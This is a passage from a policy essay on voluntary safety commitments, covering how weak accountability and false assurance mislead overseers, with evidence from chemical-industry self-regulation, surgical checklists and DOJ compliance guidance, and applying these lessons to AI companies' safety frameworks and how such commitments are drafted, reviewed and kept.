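### What weak punishment changes

If most breaches go unnoticed, unmet commitments damage trust less than the model suggests. Suppose that observers learn of only one breach in ten, and that nobody announces kept promises. An observer who hears nothing after the deadline should then raise their estimate of the chance that the company is a keeper from 60% to about 61%, even if the company has in fact broken its promise.

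Karnofsky expected companies to work hard on safeguards because missing a public standard would be embarrassing. Suppose a safeguard costs $20 million, and being caught without it would cost the company $100 million in lost business. A company that cared only about money would build the safeguard only if it thought the chance of being caught was above 20%. The companies that let their climate targets disappear seem to have faced a much lower chance than that, which weakens the case for voluntary commitments.

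Weak punishment for broken promises also makes promises less informative from the start. If a company gets good publicity for making a promise and loses little by breaking it, companies that don't intend to keep their promises will make as many as companies that do. Observers then learn almost nothing from the fact that a company has made a promise, even a precise and sincere one.

The punishment that does exist for abandoning safety promises is uneven. Anthropic wrote down a clear promise, withdrew it publicly and explained why, and it got months of criticism. A company that had promised "appropriate safeguards where feasible", or had stopped following its policy without telling anyone, would have got none. A company watching this could conclude that it should make vague promises or break its promises quietly.

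Critics can correct some of this by spending less time on announcements and more on deadlines. A dated promise is easy to check if someone has written down the date. For example, EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026) reports that Anthropic's October roadmap set a goal of producing a policy framework on the pace of AI development by January 15, 2027.

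## How unmet standards mislead boards, regulators and the public

Anyone can check Anthropic's website on January 15 to see whether its framework is there. Most safety commitments are much harder to check. To learn whether a company tests its models as promised, an overseer needs the test records, staff who are willing to talk, and the expertise to understand both. Reading the commitment takes only an afternoon, so an overseer with many companies to watch may treat the document as evidence of what a company does and check that company less. If the company isn't following the document, the overseer will wrongly believe the risk is under control.

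False assurance is most dangerous when it changes what the overseer does. An inspector who believes a misleading document but visits anyway can still find the problem.

### When a standard is worse than none

Suppose a chemical plant has no written safety standard, but government inspectors visit regularly and the chance of a serious accident is 5% a year. If the plant wrote a good standard and followed it, the chance would be 2%, even without inspectors. The plant writes the standard, and the inspectors read it and stop coming. If the plant then ignores the standard, the chance rises to 10%.

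If the plant follows its standard a share *p* of the time, the average yearly risk in percent is 2*p* + 10(1 − *p*), or 10 − 8*p*. This is below the original 5% only if *p* is above 62.5%. If the plant follows the standard half the time, the risk is 6%, which is higher than the 5% it would be with no standard.

| How often the plant follows its standard | Yearly risk if inspectors stop coming | Yearly risk if inspectors keep coming |
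|---|---|---|
| Never | 10% | 5% |
| 50% of the time | 6% | 3.5% |
| 62.5% of the time | 5% | 3.1% |
| 80% of the time | 3.6% | 2.6% |
| Always | 2% | 2% |

If the inspectors keep coming, the standard can't do harm in this example, because the risk stays at 5% even if the plant ignores it. If the inspectors only cut back their visits, so that ignoring the standard means a 7% risk instead of 10%, the plant has to follow the standard just over 40% of the time for it to reduce the risk.

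Inspectors who skip one plant can spend the time at a more dangerous one, which may reduce accidents overall. It can therefore make sense to inspect a company less when it has a good standard, as long as inspectors can tell whether the company follows it.

### Policies that exist for outsiders

In 1977 the sociologists John Meyer and Brian Rowan argued that organizations keep policies they don't follow because outsiders expect respectable organizations to have them. Organizations adopt these policies whether or not they help with the work, and when the policies get in the way, staff carry on as before. Sociologists call a lasting gap between formal policy and daily practice decoupling. Meyer and Rowan also thought that organizations protect this gap by avoiding close inspection, and that outsiders often go along with this because they assume everyone acts in good faith.

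Patricia Bromley and Walter Powell pointed out in 2012 that an organization can also follow a policy faithfully without achieving the policy's purpose. A warehouse might hold a safety quiz every morning while the brakes on its forklifts wear out. An auditor who checked whether the quizzes took place would find full compliance.

In a 2010 study, Tammy MacLean and Michael Behnam described a more harmful case, a financial services company whose compliance programme looked legitimate to outsiders but had little to do with how the company did business. Its apparent legitimacy helped misconduct spread without attracting attention. Employees could see that the programme was mostly for show, which made the misconduct seem normal to them. The company lost its good reputation when the misconduct came out.

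This is a single company, and researchers had reason to study it because it had gone wrong. A company with an equally hollow programme but honest staff would probably never have become a case study.

### Do regulators really check less?

In *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up*, Toffel and Short (2008) measured how American environmental regulators respond when companies promise to police themselves. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) offers lower penalties to companies that agree to look for their own violations and report them. Toffel and Short compared 688 facilities that had reported violations with more than 19,000 that had not, matching them by industry and by recent history of inspections, violations and enforcement.

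After a facility reported a violation, regulators conducted 17% fewer Clean Air Act inspections there than they otherwise would have. This is good evidence that overseers relax their scrutiny, though these regulators seem to have done so selectively.

| Facilities that reported violations | Change in inspections | Change in abnormal toxic releases |
|---|---|---|
| No citations in the recent past | 23% fewer | 23% fewer |
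| At least one recent citation | No clear change | No clear change |

Abnormal releases happen outside normal operations, such as when a tank ruptures. The facilities that regulators visited less often were also the ones whose releases fell. Toffel and Short conclude that regulators were not "fooled" by companies with poor records.

Unlike someone who has only a company's policy to read, the regulators knew each facility's record of violations. Admitting a violation is also a more convincing sign of good intentions than publishing a promise. Toffel and Short argue that a gesture separates careful companies from careless ones only if the careless ones would lose too much by faking it. The main weakness of their study is that companies reported the abnormal releases themselves, so a facility that expected fewer inspections could have underreported them.

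Regulators sometimes reward companies by checking them less. In *Voluntary Pollution Reductions and the Enforcement of Environmental Law*, Innes and Sam (2008) found evidence that companies joined an American pollution programme partly because they expected less scrutiny, and that they got it. In Mexico, according to Vidovic and Khanna (2011), a company with a "Clean Industry" certificate can delay inspections and possible fines. The US workplace safety agency exempts some employers from routine inspections, but Toffel and Short note that those employers need low injury rates as well as a comprehensive safety programme. The injury-rate requirement makes it harder to qualify with a written programme alone.

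### Responsible Care and pollution

Responsible Care, which the main American chemical trade association created in 1989, is the best-studied example of an industry's written safety standards. Five years earlier, a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, had killed thousands of people. The public had a poor opinion of the industry, and people who didn't live near a chemical plant rarely distinguished one company from another.

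The association required every member to adopt Responsible Care's ten principles and six codes, which contained more than 100 management practices. Members had to reduce waste continually, but the codes set no maximum level of pollution, and each company chose its own target and how to meet it. Companies also assessed their own progress, and each chief executive signed the assessment, but nobody outside the company had to verify it. When King and Lenox tested whether the programme reduced pollution (*Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, 2000), the association had never expelled a member for falling short.

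King and Lenox used the reports on toxic emissions that larger American plants must send to the EPA. Their data covered 3,606 chemical plants and about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996. Only about 130 to 160 of the companies belonged to the programme at any one time, but they were large and had about a third of the plants. King and Lenox gave more weight to more toxic chemicals, and compared each plant's emissions with the level expected for a plant of its size in the same part of the industry.

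Members were dirtier than comparable companies when the programme began, and they then improved more slowly. From 1990, non-members' annual cuts in total emissions were about 11 percentage points larger than before, while members' cuts were less than two points larger.

King and Lenox were more confident that the programme failed to make members better than that it made them worse. When they controlled for each company's fixed characteristics, the difference in how fast members and non-members improved relative to their peers was no longer statistically significant. But this method relies on companies that joined or left during the period, and there weren't many.

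They also considered several innocent explanations. Members may have reported their emissions more carefully and so looked dirtier than they were. Plants within the same branch of the industry can make quite different products. Responsible Care may also have worked mainly on non-members, by drawing campaigners' and neighbours' attention to the companies that had not joined. If so, the programme could have reduced pollution even though its members lagged. Toxicity-weighted emissions across the industry fell by nearly half during the study.

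Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, tried to address a problem in the earlier study. Companies chose whether to join, so members may have differed from non-members in ways that affect pollution. For instance, companies that found it hard to cut emissions might have joined to get help, which would make the programme look worse than it was.

To address this, they looked for reasons to join that had nothing to do with the plant they were measuring. If local politicians pressed Dow Chemical to clean up a plant in New Jersey, for example, joining Responsible Care would cost Dow less, because it would have to do some of the work anyway. Dow's plant in Louisiana would then join too, even though nobody there had put pressure on it. Comparing plants like the one in Louisiana with similar plants outside the programme should therefore show the effect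 of membership itself.

The data covered 3,278 plants owned by 1,759 companies from 1988 to 2001. On average, membership in the programme raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% relative to similar plants outside it. Pollution across all the plants was falling by about 4% a year, so the increase offset nearly four years of reductions.

That estimate assumes that events in New Jersey don't affect pollution in Louisiana. If Dow responded to the pressure by moving dirty production from New Jersey to Louisiana, the method would make Responsible Care look worse than it was. The programme would look better than it was if Dow learned something in New Jersey that helped it clean up in Louisiana. The size of the effect also changed between versions of the research. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger's *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, an earlier draft that covered fewer plants, found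 an increase of 7–9% in air pollution relative to plant size, and only in some versions of their analysis. Both drafts found no average reduction.

### Was false assurance the cause?

King and Lenox suggest that Responsible Care may have worked as a "smoke screen". Without the program, companies would have responded to public pressure in different ways, and outsiders could have used those differences to identify the worst polluters. Once a careless company could display the same symbol as a careful one, it could escape some of the pressure and put less effort into cutting pollution.

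The results fit this explanation, but neither study measured whether regulators, neighbours or campaigners paid less attention to members. The studies also didn't check which companies followed the codes. According to King and Lenox, a company could satisfy the waste requirement by using less paper in its offices. Some members may therefore have complied fully and still polluted more, as in the warehouse with the safety quizzes.

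The programme may have had opposite effects on pollution and accidents. *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013) studied 2,963 plants over the same years and found that membership reduced accidents. One possible reason is that an explosion destroys a company's own equipment and makes the news, while a little extra pollution mostly harms other people and is hard to notice. Managers might follow the parts of a standard that protect the company and neglect the rest.

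### What changed when outsiders began to check

The chemical industry responded to the criticism by changing the programme. An industry representative quoted in the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002) pointed to a new management system and a mandatory security programme with outside verification. From 2005, every participating company had to obtain certification from an independent party, according to *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation*.

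In Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, King cites a federal government report that found his research with Lenox played a direct role in improving Responsible Care. He also notes that successful programmes often use third parties to check compliance. But Responsible Care introduced its new management system at about the same time as certification, so their effects are difficult to separate. The two pollution studies end in 1996 and 2001, so they apply only to the programme without mandatory certification.

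Nuclear operators faced stronger outside pressure than chemical companies did. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, American operators set up an association to inspect one another. King and Lenox cite research by Joseph Rees, who considered it highly successful at reducing the risk of accidents. Twice, the association showed its findings about a member to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which then inspected the plants itself and ordered one to shut down. Nuclear operators were also fewer than chemical companies and faced less competition, so the regulator may not be the only reason the association succeeded.

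### Surgical checklists in Ontario

Hospitals provide a clearer example of records that looked much better than the results. Surgical teams use checklists to confirm, for example, that they have the right patient and the right operation. A 2009 study of the World Health Organization's 19-item checklist reported that the in-hospital death rate fell from 1.5% to 0.8% after hospitals began using it. Hospitals around the world adopted it, and from July 2010 Ontario required its hospitals to report publicly how often they used a surgical checklist.

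Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues (2014), in *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada*, compared operations at 101 hospitals before and after each one introduced a checklist, with more than 100,000 operations in each period. Hospitals reported using checklists in at least 98% of operations after June 2010.

| | Before the checklist | After the checklist |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths in hospital or within 30 days of surgery | 0.71% | 0.65% |
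| Surgical complications | 3.86% | 3.82% |

Neither change was statistically significant. The results are consistent with anything from a 20% fall in the odds of death to a 3% rise, so the checklists may still have saved some lives. But a benefit as large as the near-halving of deaths in the 2009 study is very unlikely.

Urbach and colleagues suggest that staff may not have used the checklists properly. Ontario did not require formal team training, and hospitals usually had a coordinator, often a nurse, decide whether a team had completed the list. In a Dutch hospital that made the checklist mandatory, teams fully completed it in only 39% of operations. The odds of death fell sharply for patients whose teams had completed the whole list, but not for the others. Teams are more likely to skip items when a patient is already in serious trouble, so this isn't strong evidence that the list saved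 lives.

The patient safety expert Lucian Leape also doubted Ontario's figures. The Hospitalist's *Self-reported ‘100%’ compliance unlikely* draws on his editorial accompanying the study.

*Does the Surgical Safety Checklist need a co-pilot?* (2025) compared medical records with video of 45 gynaecological operations in one operating room. The records indicated that staff had completed 89% of the checklist items, but the video showed that they had completed only 47%. Staff had at least begun the first two of the checklist's three stages in every operation, so a record that the team "did the checklist" could be true without revealing most of the items they skipped. This small sample from a single room can't establish what happened in Ontario a decade earlier.

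The checklist itself may also be less effective than people hoped. Staff in the earlier studies may have worked more carefully because they knew researchers were watching. Hospitals that saw improvements were probably more likely to publish their results. If the checklist has little effect, Ontario's hospitals could have used it almost every time, as they reported, without saving many lives.

Ontario's experience supports only part of the argument about false assurance. Anyone who took the compliance figures as evidence of safer surgery would probably have been wrong. But there is no sign that the government or the hospitals dropped other precautions because of them, and deaths didn't rise.

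### How prosecutors try to see past paper

American prosecutors have to judge compliance programmes when they decide whether to charge a company with a crime. A company with an effective programme can hope for more lenient treatment, so it has a reason to make the programme look good. The Department of Justice's *Evaluation of Corporate Compliance Programs* (2024) gives prosecutors three basic questions to ask:

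- Is the programme well designed?
- Does the company apply it in good faith, with enough resources and authority behind it?
- Does it work in practice?

Prosecutors may also ask more specific questions under each of these, such as whether compliance staff can get the data they need, whether the company has tested its controls, and whether it tracks which policies employees look up. Brooke Glen, the psychiatric hospital, would have struggled to answer the last of these because it could not show whether staff had ever had access to its slides on violence. Prosecutors consider the programme both as it was at the time of the offence and as it is when they decide on charges, so a company gets some credit for fixing it in between.

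The Department of Justice revised its corporate compliance guidance in September 2024 to cover the risk that a company might misuse AI, according to a speech published on the CLS Blue Sky Blog as *DOJ Announces Revisions to Corporate Compliance Guidance*. On December 3, 2026, it announced separate guidance for companies that develop, deploy or use "SI" (Department of Justice, 2026). "SI" stands for "super intelligence", the department's term for advanced AI, according to Compliance Week's *DOJ guidance sets the bar for what prosecutors expect* (2026). Prosecutors have not yet had time to apply the new guidance to a case.

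Asking whether a programme works in practice helps people avoid being misled by a document. But prosecutors usually ask only after they suspect a crime, when they can demand records and question employees. A board or a customer has to decide whether to trust a company before anything has gone wrong, and usually with much less access. Prosecutors can also judge a programme too harshly, because one that prevented a hundred crimes may look like a failure after it misses one.

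### Have AI frameworks caused anyone to relax?

Regulators, business customers, investors and journalists have reason to rely on AI companies' safety frameworks, but a company's directors may be especially easy to mislead. They meet only occasionally, and managers decide most of what they see. Anthropic's first policy dealt with this by requiring a named officer to report deficiencies to the board every quarter, which helps only if the officer hears about them.

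Overseers have little evidence that they should trust the frameworks. As Gallagher points out, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* found that the frameworks' effectiveness remains uncertain. The study of the White House commitments doesn't provide that evidence, because it mainly measured what companies disclosed.

Even so, there appears to be no documented case of an overseer checking an AI company less because it had published a framework. The closest is the EU's decision to presume that companies following its Code of Practice comply with the AI Act. Like Mexico's certificates, this is a deliberate exchange, but in return the AI Office sees each company's unredacted framework and its reasons for any departures.

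US regulators had almost no inspections of AI developers to cut back, which changes the calculation in the chemical plant example. If inspectors never visit the plant, the risk is already 10%, so a standard makes people safer if the plant follows it even occasionally, and leaves them no worse off if the plant ignores it completely.

A framework could still do harm if lawmakers saw it as a reason not to require inspections. California dropped a planned audit requirement from SB 53, and New York dropped one from the RAISE Act. Lawmakers might have thought that the companies' frameworks made audits less necessary, but lobbying, cost or a shortage of qualified auditors could explain both decisions just as well. This kind of harm is very hard to prove, because proving it requires knowing what a legislature would have done if the companies had promised nothing.

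Some overseers have responded to frameworks by checking companies more closely. The Midas Project has used them to accuse OpenAI of breaking the law, and Florida has quoted one in a lawsuit. These overseers already distrusted the companies. People who read a framework, find it convincing and do nothing are the most likely to be falsely reassured, but researchers can't count them because they leave no record.

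### Third-party compliance reviews

An overseer who can't check whether an AI company is following its own safety framework could rely on an independent reviewer. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood et al., 2025) proposes such reviews, which Anthropic and G42, a technology company in the United Arab Emirates, had already committed to commissioning. A reviewer might read internal test results, interview staff and compare the findings with the framework.

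How much this would help depends on how the commitment goes unmet.

| What the company does | What a compliance reviewer could find |
|---|---|
| Openly breaks a commitment | Whether managers knew, and why they went ahead |
| Quietly stops doing what it promised | The lapse itself, from records and interviews |
| Reads its own words conveniently | When it adopted that reading, and whether its staff had understood the text differently |
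| Rewrites the commitment before it falls due | Full compliance with the new text, unless the reviewer also compares it with the old one |
| Uses vague wording | That nobody can judge whether the company complied |

Reviews would be most useful where a company has quietly stopped doing something. A reviewer with access to OpenAI's accounts could have established how much computing power the superalignment team received, without waiting for its members to resign and talk. Reviews could also protect a company from unfair suspicion. If Google ran the extra safety tests on Deep Think that it says it ran, a reviewer could confirm this without publishing the tests.

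Homewood and colleagues acknowledge that reviews have drawbacks. Outsiders would see sensitive information, which could leak. The company has to pay for the review and spend staff time on it, and a bad result could damage its reputation. Companies can reduce some of these drawbacks by borrowing practices from other industries, and they can start with a modest review and expand it later.

A company that chooses and pays its reviewer might also prefer one who doesn't look too hard. Reviews can also come too late. Anthropic's policy provides for a review of its main procedures about once a year, but the company released several major models in 2026. A reviewer could discover in December that the company had skipped a test in February, long after customers began using the model. Reviewing compliance before each release would prevent this, but would slow the company down.

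A compliance review also can't fix a weak standard. Homewood and colleagues distinguish these reviews from adequacy reviews, in which an outsider judges whether the framework and the company's implementation of it are enough to control the risk. A company with a thin framework, like the one Anthropic wrote for SB 53, could easily pass a compliance review but fail an adequacy review.

Passing an audit could even increase the risk. Suppose the chemical plant's standard is so weak that following it perfectly only reduces the risk from 10% to 8%. An honest auditor confirms that the plant always follows it. If the inspectors read the auditor's report and stop coming, the risk rises from 5% to 8%, although nobody has broken a promise or lied. The inspectors might have kept visiting if they had only the plant's own claim that it followed the standard.

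It is much harder to review whether a framework is adequate than whether a company complied with it. A compliance reviewer can compare a promise with a record, but nobody yet has reliable evidence about which safeguards are sufficient for the most capable AI models, so two competent experts could disagree about the same framework. A compliance reviewer could more easily reduce the danger of misleading readers by stating prominently what the framework doesn't require.

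## Matching the detail of a commitment to an organization's capacity to keep it

The people who draft a safety framework can prevent more problems than outside reviewers can, because they can work out what the company is able to do before it promises anything. Reviewers can warn readers about a weak framework only after the company has written it.

Deciding how strict a commitment should be involves five separate choices, though people often discuss it as one. A company can get one of them right and another badly wrong. The examples in the table come from an imaginary developer that tests its models for hacking ability.

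| Choice | Less of it, and more of it | What more of it buys | What more of it costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specificity | "We test our models" / "We run these 40 tests on every model and publish the scores on release day" | Outsiders can tell whether the company complied | Small departures become visible breaches, and specific statements carry more legal risk |
| Difficulty | Keep out amateur hackers / keep out state-backed hackers | More protection, if the company succeeds | A lower chance of success |
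| Number | Three commitments / thirty | The company covers more dangers | The commitments compete for the same staff |
| Time horizon | This release / every release until 2030 | Other people can plan around the promise | The company has to guess what it will need and be able to afford |
| Conditionality | "We will" / "We will, unless a competitor doesn't" | Fewer promises turn out to be harmful or impossible | Readers have to find out whether the condition holds |

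A commitment can be specific and still easy to keep. For example, almost any company could keep the commitment "One employee will spend an hour trying to misuse each model." A vague commitment such as "We will keep our models safe" may be impossible for any company to keep. A company that worries about promising too much should usually make its commitment easier rather than vaguer, because vague wording makes a breach less likely only by telling readers so little.

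Vague wording also lets companies credit themselves for work that may not meet a commitment. Wang and colleagues found that Salesforce counted its rewards for reporting security flaws towards its White House commitments, without specifying that the rewards covered its AI systems. Meta counted the information it publishes about its models as "information sharing", although the researchers took that term to mean sharing beyond public disclosure. Neither company was necessarily dishonest, because the wording allowed both readings.

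A commitment can include numbers and still be ambiguous. In February 2026 Anthropic defined a danger threshold as AI that could compress two years of progress into one. Readers noticed that this could mean doubling the rate at which AI improves or doubling researchers' productivity, which might speed up progress by much less. In April Anthropic clarified that it meant the rate of improvement.

A long time horizon makes it harder to be specific. Anthropic admits in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) that it can't give "highly specific advance detail" about the tests and safeguards that future models will need. Its older policy specified safeguards for two levels beyond its current models, according to Williams and Freund, while the new one covers only the next level. A developer that wants to make a ten-year promise would do better to promise a procedure, such as publishing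 its test results, than a particular test that may be useless in two years.

### When is a commitment worth publishing?

Suppose that keeping a commitment is worth *B* compared with never making it, and that breaking it costs *C*. If the organization has a chance *p* of keeping it, the commitment is worth *pB* − (1 − *p*)*C* on average. This is positive when

*p* > *C* / (*B* + *C*).

In the earlier chemical plant example, *B* was 3 percentage points of yearly risk and *C* was 5, so the rule gives the same threshold as before, 5/8, or 62.5%.

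The threshold depends heavily on what other people do when they believe the promise and how soon they learn that the organization has broken it.

| Situation | *B* | *C* | Publish if *p* is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspectors stop coming and don't hear about lapses | 3 | 5 | 62.5% |
| The plant reports its lapses and the inspectors soon return | 3 | 1 | 25% |
| People give up their only other protection | 3 | 27 | 90% |

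A company that reports its lapses quickly can therefore justify more ambitious commitments, even if it gets no better at keeping them. It should also estimate *p* assuming the commitment will be public, since a public goal can make staff work harder.

A commitment that passes the threshold is better than silence, but a more modest one may be better still. Suppose keeping a demanding commitment is worth 3 and the company has a 70% chance of keeping it, while keeping a modest one is worth 2 and the chance is 95%. Breaking either is worth −5. The demanding commitment is then worth 0.6 on average and the modest one 1.65, so the company should publish the modest one. It should prefer the demanding one only if it can raise the chance of keeping it above about 83%.

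The threshold for publishing also depends on whose gains and losses are counted. A company might expect a promise to bring publicity worth 3 and breaking it to bring a loss of only 1. It would then publish whenever *p* is above 25%, even if publishing makes the public safer only when *p* is above 62.5%. A company that feared a ruinous lawsuit might put *C* at 20 and stay silent unless *p* was above 87%. Weak accountability therefore encourages companies to promise too much, while very harsh penalties deter some commitments that would have helped the public.

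### How many commitments can a team keep?

If a company makes 20 independent commitments and has a 95% chance of keeping each, it has only a 36% chance of keeping all of them (0.95²⁰). With eight commitments and a 98% chance of keeping each, that rises to 85%.

The public may still prefer the longer list if each commitment protects people from a different danger, because the company keeps 19 of those 20 commitments on average, compared with fewer than eight from the shorter list. Keeping every commitment matters more when they all protect the same thing, such as model weights that a thief could reach through any one gap, or when a single breach would make overseers doubt the company's other commitments.

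The more common reason to keep a list of safety commitments short is that each new commitment takes time away from the others. For example, four people who each work 40 hours a week have 960 hours in a six-week release cycle. If each commitment takes 150 hours, they can keep only six.

That calculation assumes that nothing goes wrong.

| What happens | Hours available | Hours per commitment | Commitments the team can keep |
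|---|---|---|---|
| Everything goes to plan | 960 | 150 | 6 |
| Each task takes 10% longer | 960 | 165 | 5 |
| One person leaves | 720 | 150 | 4 |
| The company moves the release forward by two weeks | 640 | 150 | 4 |

A team that had promised six would fail in every case except the first. Promising four and describing the other two as goals would be safer.

The table also shows why the 36% figure is misleading for a real team. It treats failures as independent, but one resignation can break several commitments at once. In the extreme case, a single cause breaks all 20 commitments 5% of the time and nothing else goes wrong. The company then keeps every commitment 95% of the time, but when it fails, it loses all the protections at once. Such a failure is most likely when the company rushes out an important model to beat a competitor, which may be when people most need the protections.

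### How good are the estimates?

Companies have to guess how likely they are to keep a commitment, and outsiders rarely learn what they guessed. Anthropic is a partial exception because it states how confident it is about some of the goals in its Frontier Safety Roadmap. Anthropic's *Previous goals* (2026) records what happened to the goals the company has completed, changed or dropped. In the table, an alignment assessment is a check of whether a model behaves as its developer intends, and interpretability is the study of what goes on inside a model.

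| Part of a goal | Anthropic's confidence | Result, according to Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Finish an internal report on data retention by April 1, 2026 | High | Finished on March 29 |
| Start one to three ambitious security projects by April 1 | High | Done by April 2 |
| Build a system that finds jailbreaks at least as well as all its outside testers combined, by January 1, 2027 | Moderate | Done on October 6, 2026 |
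| Use interpretability in alignment assessments by October 1 | Moderate | Now an important part of the assessments |
| Check a representative sample of training data against its published principles for Claude by October 1 | Moderate | Did so at first, then stopped doing it routinely because it found nothing new |
| Thoroughly test its own arguments that its models are aligned, by October 1 | High | Did so less extensively than it had intended |

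These results are too few to show whether Anthropic's estimates are reliable, especially as the company graded itself. But one of the clearest shortfalls was on a goal it had been highly confident of meeting. It would help if Anthropic replaced "high" and "moderate" with numbers. If it gave 20 goals a 90% chance each and met only 12, anyone could see that it had been overconfident.

A company can also deliberately underestimate what it can do. Anthropic finished its jailbreak system almost three months early, after expressing only moderate confidence. It may have been lucky, AI tools may have improved faster than it expected, or it may have chosen an easy target. Outsiders can't tell which from one early finish. If a company beats every target it sets for years, its targets are probably too easy.

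### Putting a commitment into practice

Each commitment needs a named owner, because people can easily neglect a duty they all share. The Falconbridge miner waited for a check that nobody knew they had to make. Anthropic's policy gives this job to a Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees how the company carries out the policy, including whether the work has enough resources. The officer also interprets the policy and, with the chief executive, makes the final decision about whether a risk assessment is adequate. Because one person with all these jobs could excuse their own failures, Anthropic lets staff report possible violations to an executive outside the officer's chain of command, and a board member can receive complaints about the officer. A smaller organization could at least name a deputy, so that someone is still responsible for the commitment when its owner leaves.

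The owner needs a budget too. Without one, they have to compete every week for people's time with colleagues who have paying customers. This is one reason for the minimum staffing or investment that Williams and Freund suggest. But a promised budget isn't much use if nobody reports how much of it the company spends. OpenAI promised its superalignment team a definite share of computing power, and outsiders heard only after the team's leaders had left that the team wasn't getting it.

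Drafters should also write down in advance what evidence will show that the company has done the work, as Wang and colleagues recommend. Anthropic's jailbreak goal is a fairly good example. The company promised a report on whether its own findings were "more substantial in aggregate" than those of its outside testers. It then compared its system with the best human entry on eight questions, against three generations of its safeguards. The system beat the best human entry in 23 of the 24 comparisons and tied in the other. That is impressive, but Anthropic could have chosen a different comparison after seeing the results. It would have been better to specify the 24 comparisons in the original goal.

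A trial run would catch many problems that companies now discover after publishing a policy. In its 2024 list of shortfalls, Anthropic admitted that some of its tests had left out basic techniques for bringing out a model's full abilities, such as letting it reason step by step. It concluded that it needed a more flexible policy and better tracking of its compliance. It might have learned both lessons privately by following the policy for a few months before publishing it.

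A trial also gives the company a better estimate of *p*. Someone who starts with no idea how reliable a team is can use a formula from the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace, which puts the chance of success next time at (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2) after *n* successes in *n* attempts. One success gives 67%, three give 80% and eight give 90%. Eight six-week cycles take almost a year, so few companies will wait that long, and the formula assumes that future releases will resemble past ones. However long the trial lasts, the company should start the safety work immediately and delay only the promise.

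Once the commitment is public, the company should keep a log of every miss. The log reduces the harm from failures, since people who know about a lapse can protect themselves in other ways. Anthropic uses its Risk Reports this way, promising either to keep following the safeguards it describes there or to report noteworthy departures, and to discuss any Roadmap goals it has missed. A cautious lawyer may object to a log because an opponent can use it as evidence in court. The log should also record successes, because a list of failures alone makes a careful company look worse than a secretive one.

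The company should also give notice before it weakens a commitment. Anthropic promises to publish each new version of its policy on or before the day it takes effect, which allows it to give no warning. A customer who needs 60 days to change suppliers might then be unable to switch before the weaker version applies. A better rule would require 30 or 60 days' notice before weakening a commitment, except in an emergency, and none before strengthening one. It should also prevent a company from applying the weaker version to a model it is already testing. Such a rule would have stopped Anthropic from narrowing its security standard eight days before it released Claude Opus 4.

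### Promises, goals and recommendations

A company doesn't have to turn everything it wants to do into a promise. Since February 2026, Anthropic has separated what it will do from what it hopes to do and from what it thinks the whole industry should do.

| Type of statement | Example | If Anthropic falls short |
|---|---|---|
| Firm commitment | Keep its protections against misuse for chemical and biological weapons at least as strong as they are now | It has broken its policy |
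| Public goal | Complete a "strong majority" of a list of security improvements by July 1, 2027 | It reports the miss, or changes the goal and explains why |
| Recommendation for the industry | Protect model weights from state-backed thieves once AI can automate the work of large research teams | It hasn't broken a promise, because it never made one |

Anthropic had tried something similar on a small scale in October 2024, when it published "non-binding descriptions" of its planned safeguards, such as planting fake model weights to catch intruders.

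This design lets a company be honest about the gap between what it can do and what it thinks safety requires. It also makes changes of plan less damaging. In its Frontier Safety Roadmap, Anthropic (2026) reports that on May 5 it postponed part of a project on extreme security measures from May 15 to September 30 so that the same people could work on more ordinary improvements. If the deadline had been a firm commitment, the company might have kept it and left more urgent gaps open.

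The drawback is that nobody can rely on the dates. In October, Anthropic announced that it had "broadly achieved" the postponed goal, although it hadn't focused on the physical security controls that the goal mentioned. It retired an alignment goal 18 days after the target date and promised to consider what should replace it. It explained all of this publicly, which is much better than a silent lapse, but an overseer who had planned around either goal would have been disappointed.

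Some of the goals are also easier to meet than they look. Anthropic says that by January 15 it will either publish a policy proposal on the pace of AI development or explain why it decided not to. Its goal on data retention worked the same way. Anthropic had six weeks after finishing its report to set a new goal or announce that it wouldn't, and it announced that it wouldn't. Promises to "do this or explain" are almost certain to be kept, so *p* is close to 1, but *B* can be very small. They are most useful when a bad explanation would be embarrassing.

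The categories also need to stay separate in the text, and Anthropic hasn't fully managed this. It calls its Roadmap goals "not hard commitments", but its policy lists several of them under the words "We will", in a column next to the industry recommendations. One is to monitor all its critical AI development work comprehensively once its models can greatly speed up AI research. The Roadmap's target date for this monitoring is January 1, 2027. If Anthropic's models reached that capability sooner, a reader who took "We will" literally could think the company was late, even though the Roadmap's target date hadn't passed.

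Mowshowitz's more basic objection is that Anthropic promises to make a good argument that its models are safe and then decides for itself whether the argument is good. Separating promises from goals makes clear what a company has promised, but the company can still promise very little or judge itself too leniently.

### Commitments that depend on competitors

Companies can also limit their promises by making them depend on what other companies do. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) found that at least six of the thirteen organizations with safety frameworks explicitly or implicitly compared their models' risks with those of competitors' models. This could let a company weaken its safeguards after a competitor releases a similar model with weaker ones.

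To use such a clause properly, the company has to establish that the competitor's model is as dangerous as its own, that the competitor's safeguards are weaker, and that lowering its own safeguards wouldn't add much risk. All three are difficult to establish. Anthropic couldn't say for certain whether Claude Opus 4 had passed a danger threshold, and it knows much less about other companies' models. Competitors may also keep some of their safeguards secret.

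Even if the company gets the facts right, a second unsafe model can still make things worse. If a chatbot gives dangerous health advice to one user in 100,000, it will harm more people when more people use it. Criminals can also combine two models with different strengths. Williams and colleagues worry that one careless developer could lead many others to lower their safeguards at once, or that small increases in risk could build up unnoticed. If companies take turns accepting 5% more risk than the last one, the risk will be 63% higher after ten turns.

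OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) limits when the company can adjust its safety requirements in response to a competitor. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that the situation has changed. It must also acknowledge the adjustment publicly, judge that it doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk, and keep its safeguards stronger than the competitor's. This last condition should slow a race to the bottom, if OpenAI judges the competitor's safeguards correctly. But the public acknowledgement is the only condition that outsiders can easily check.

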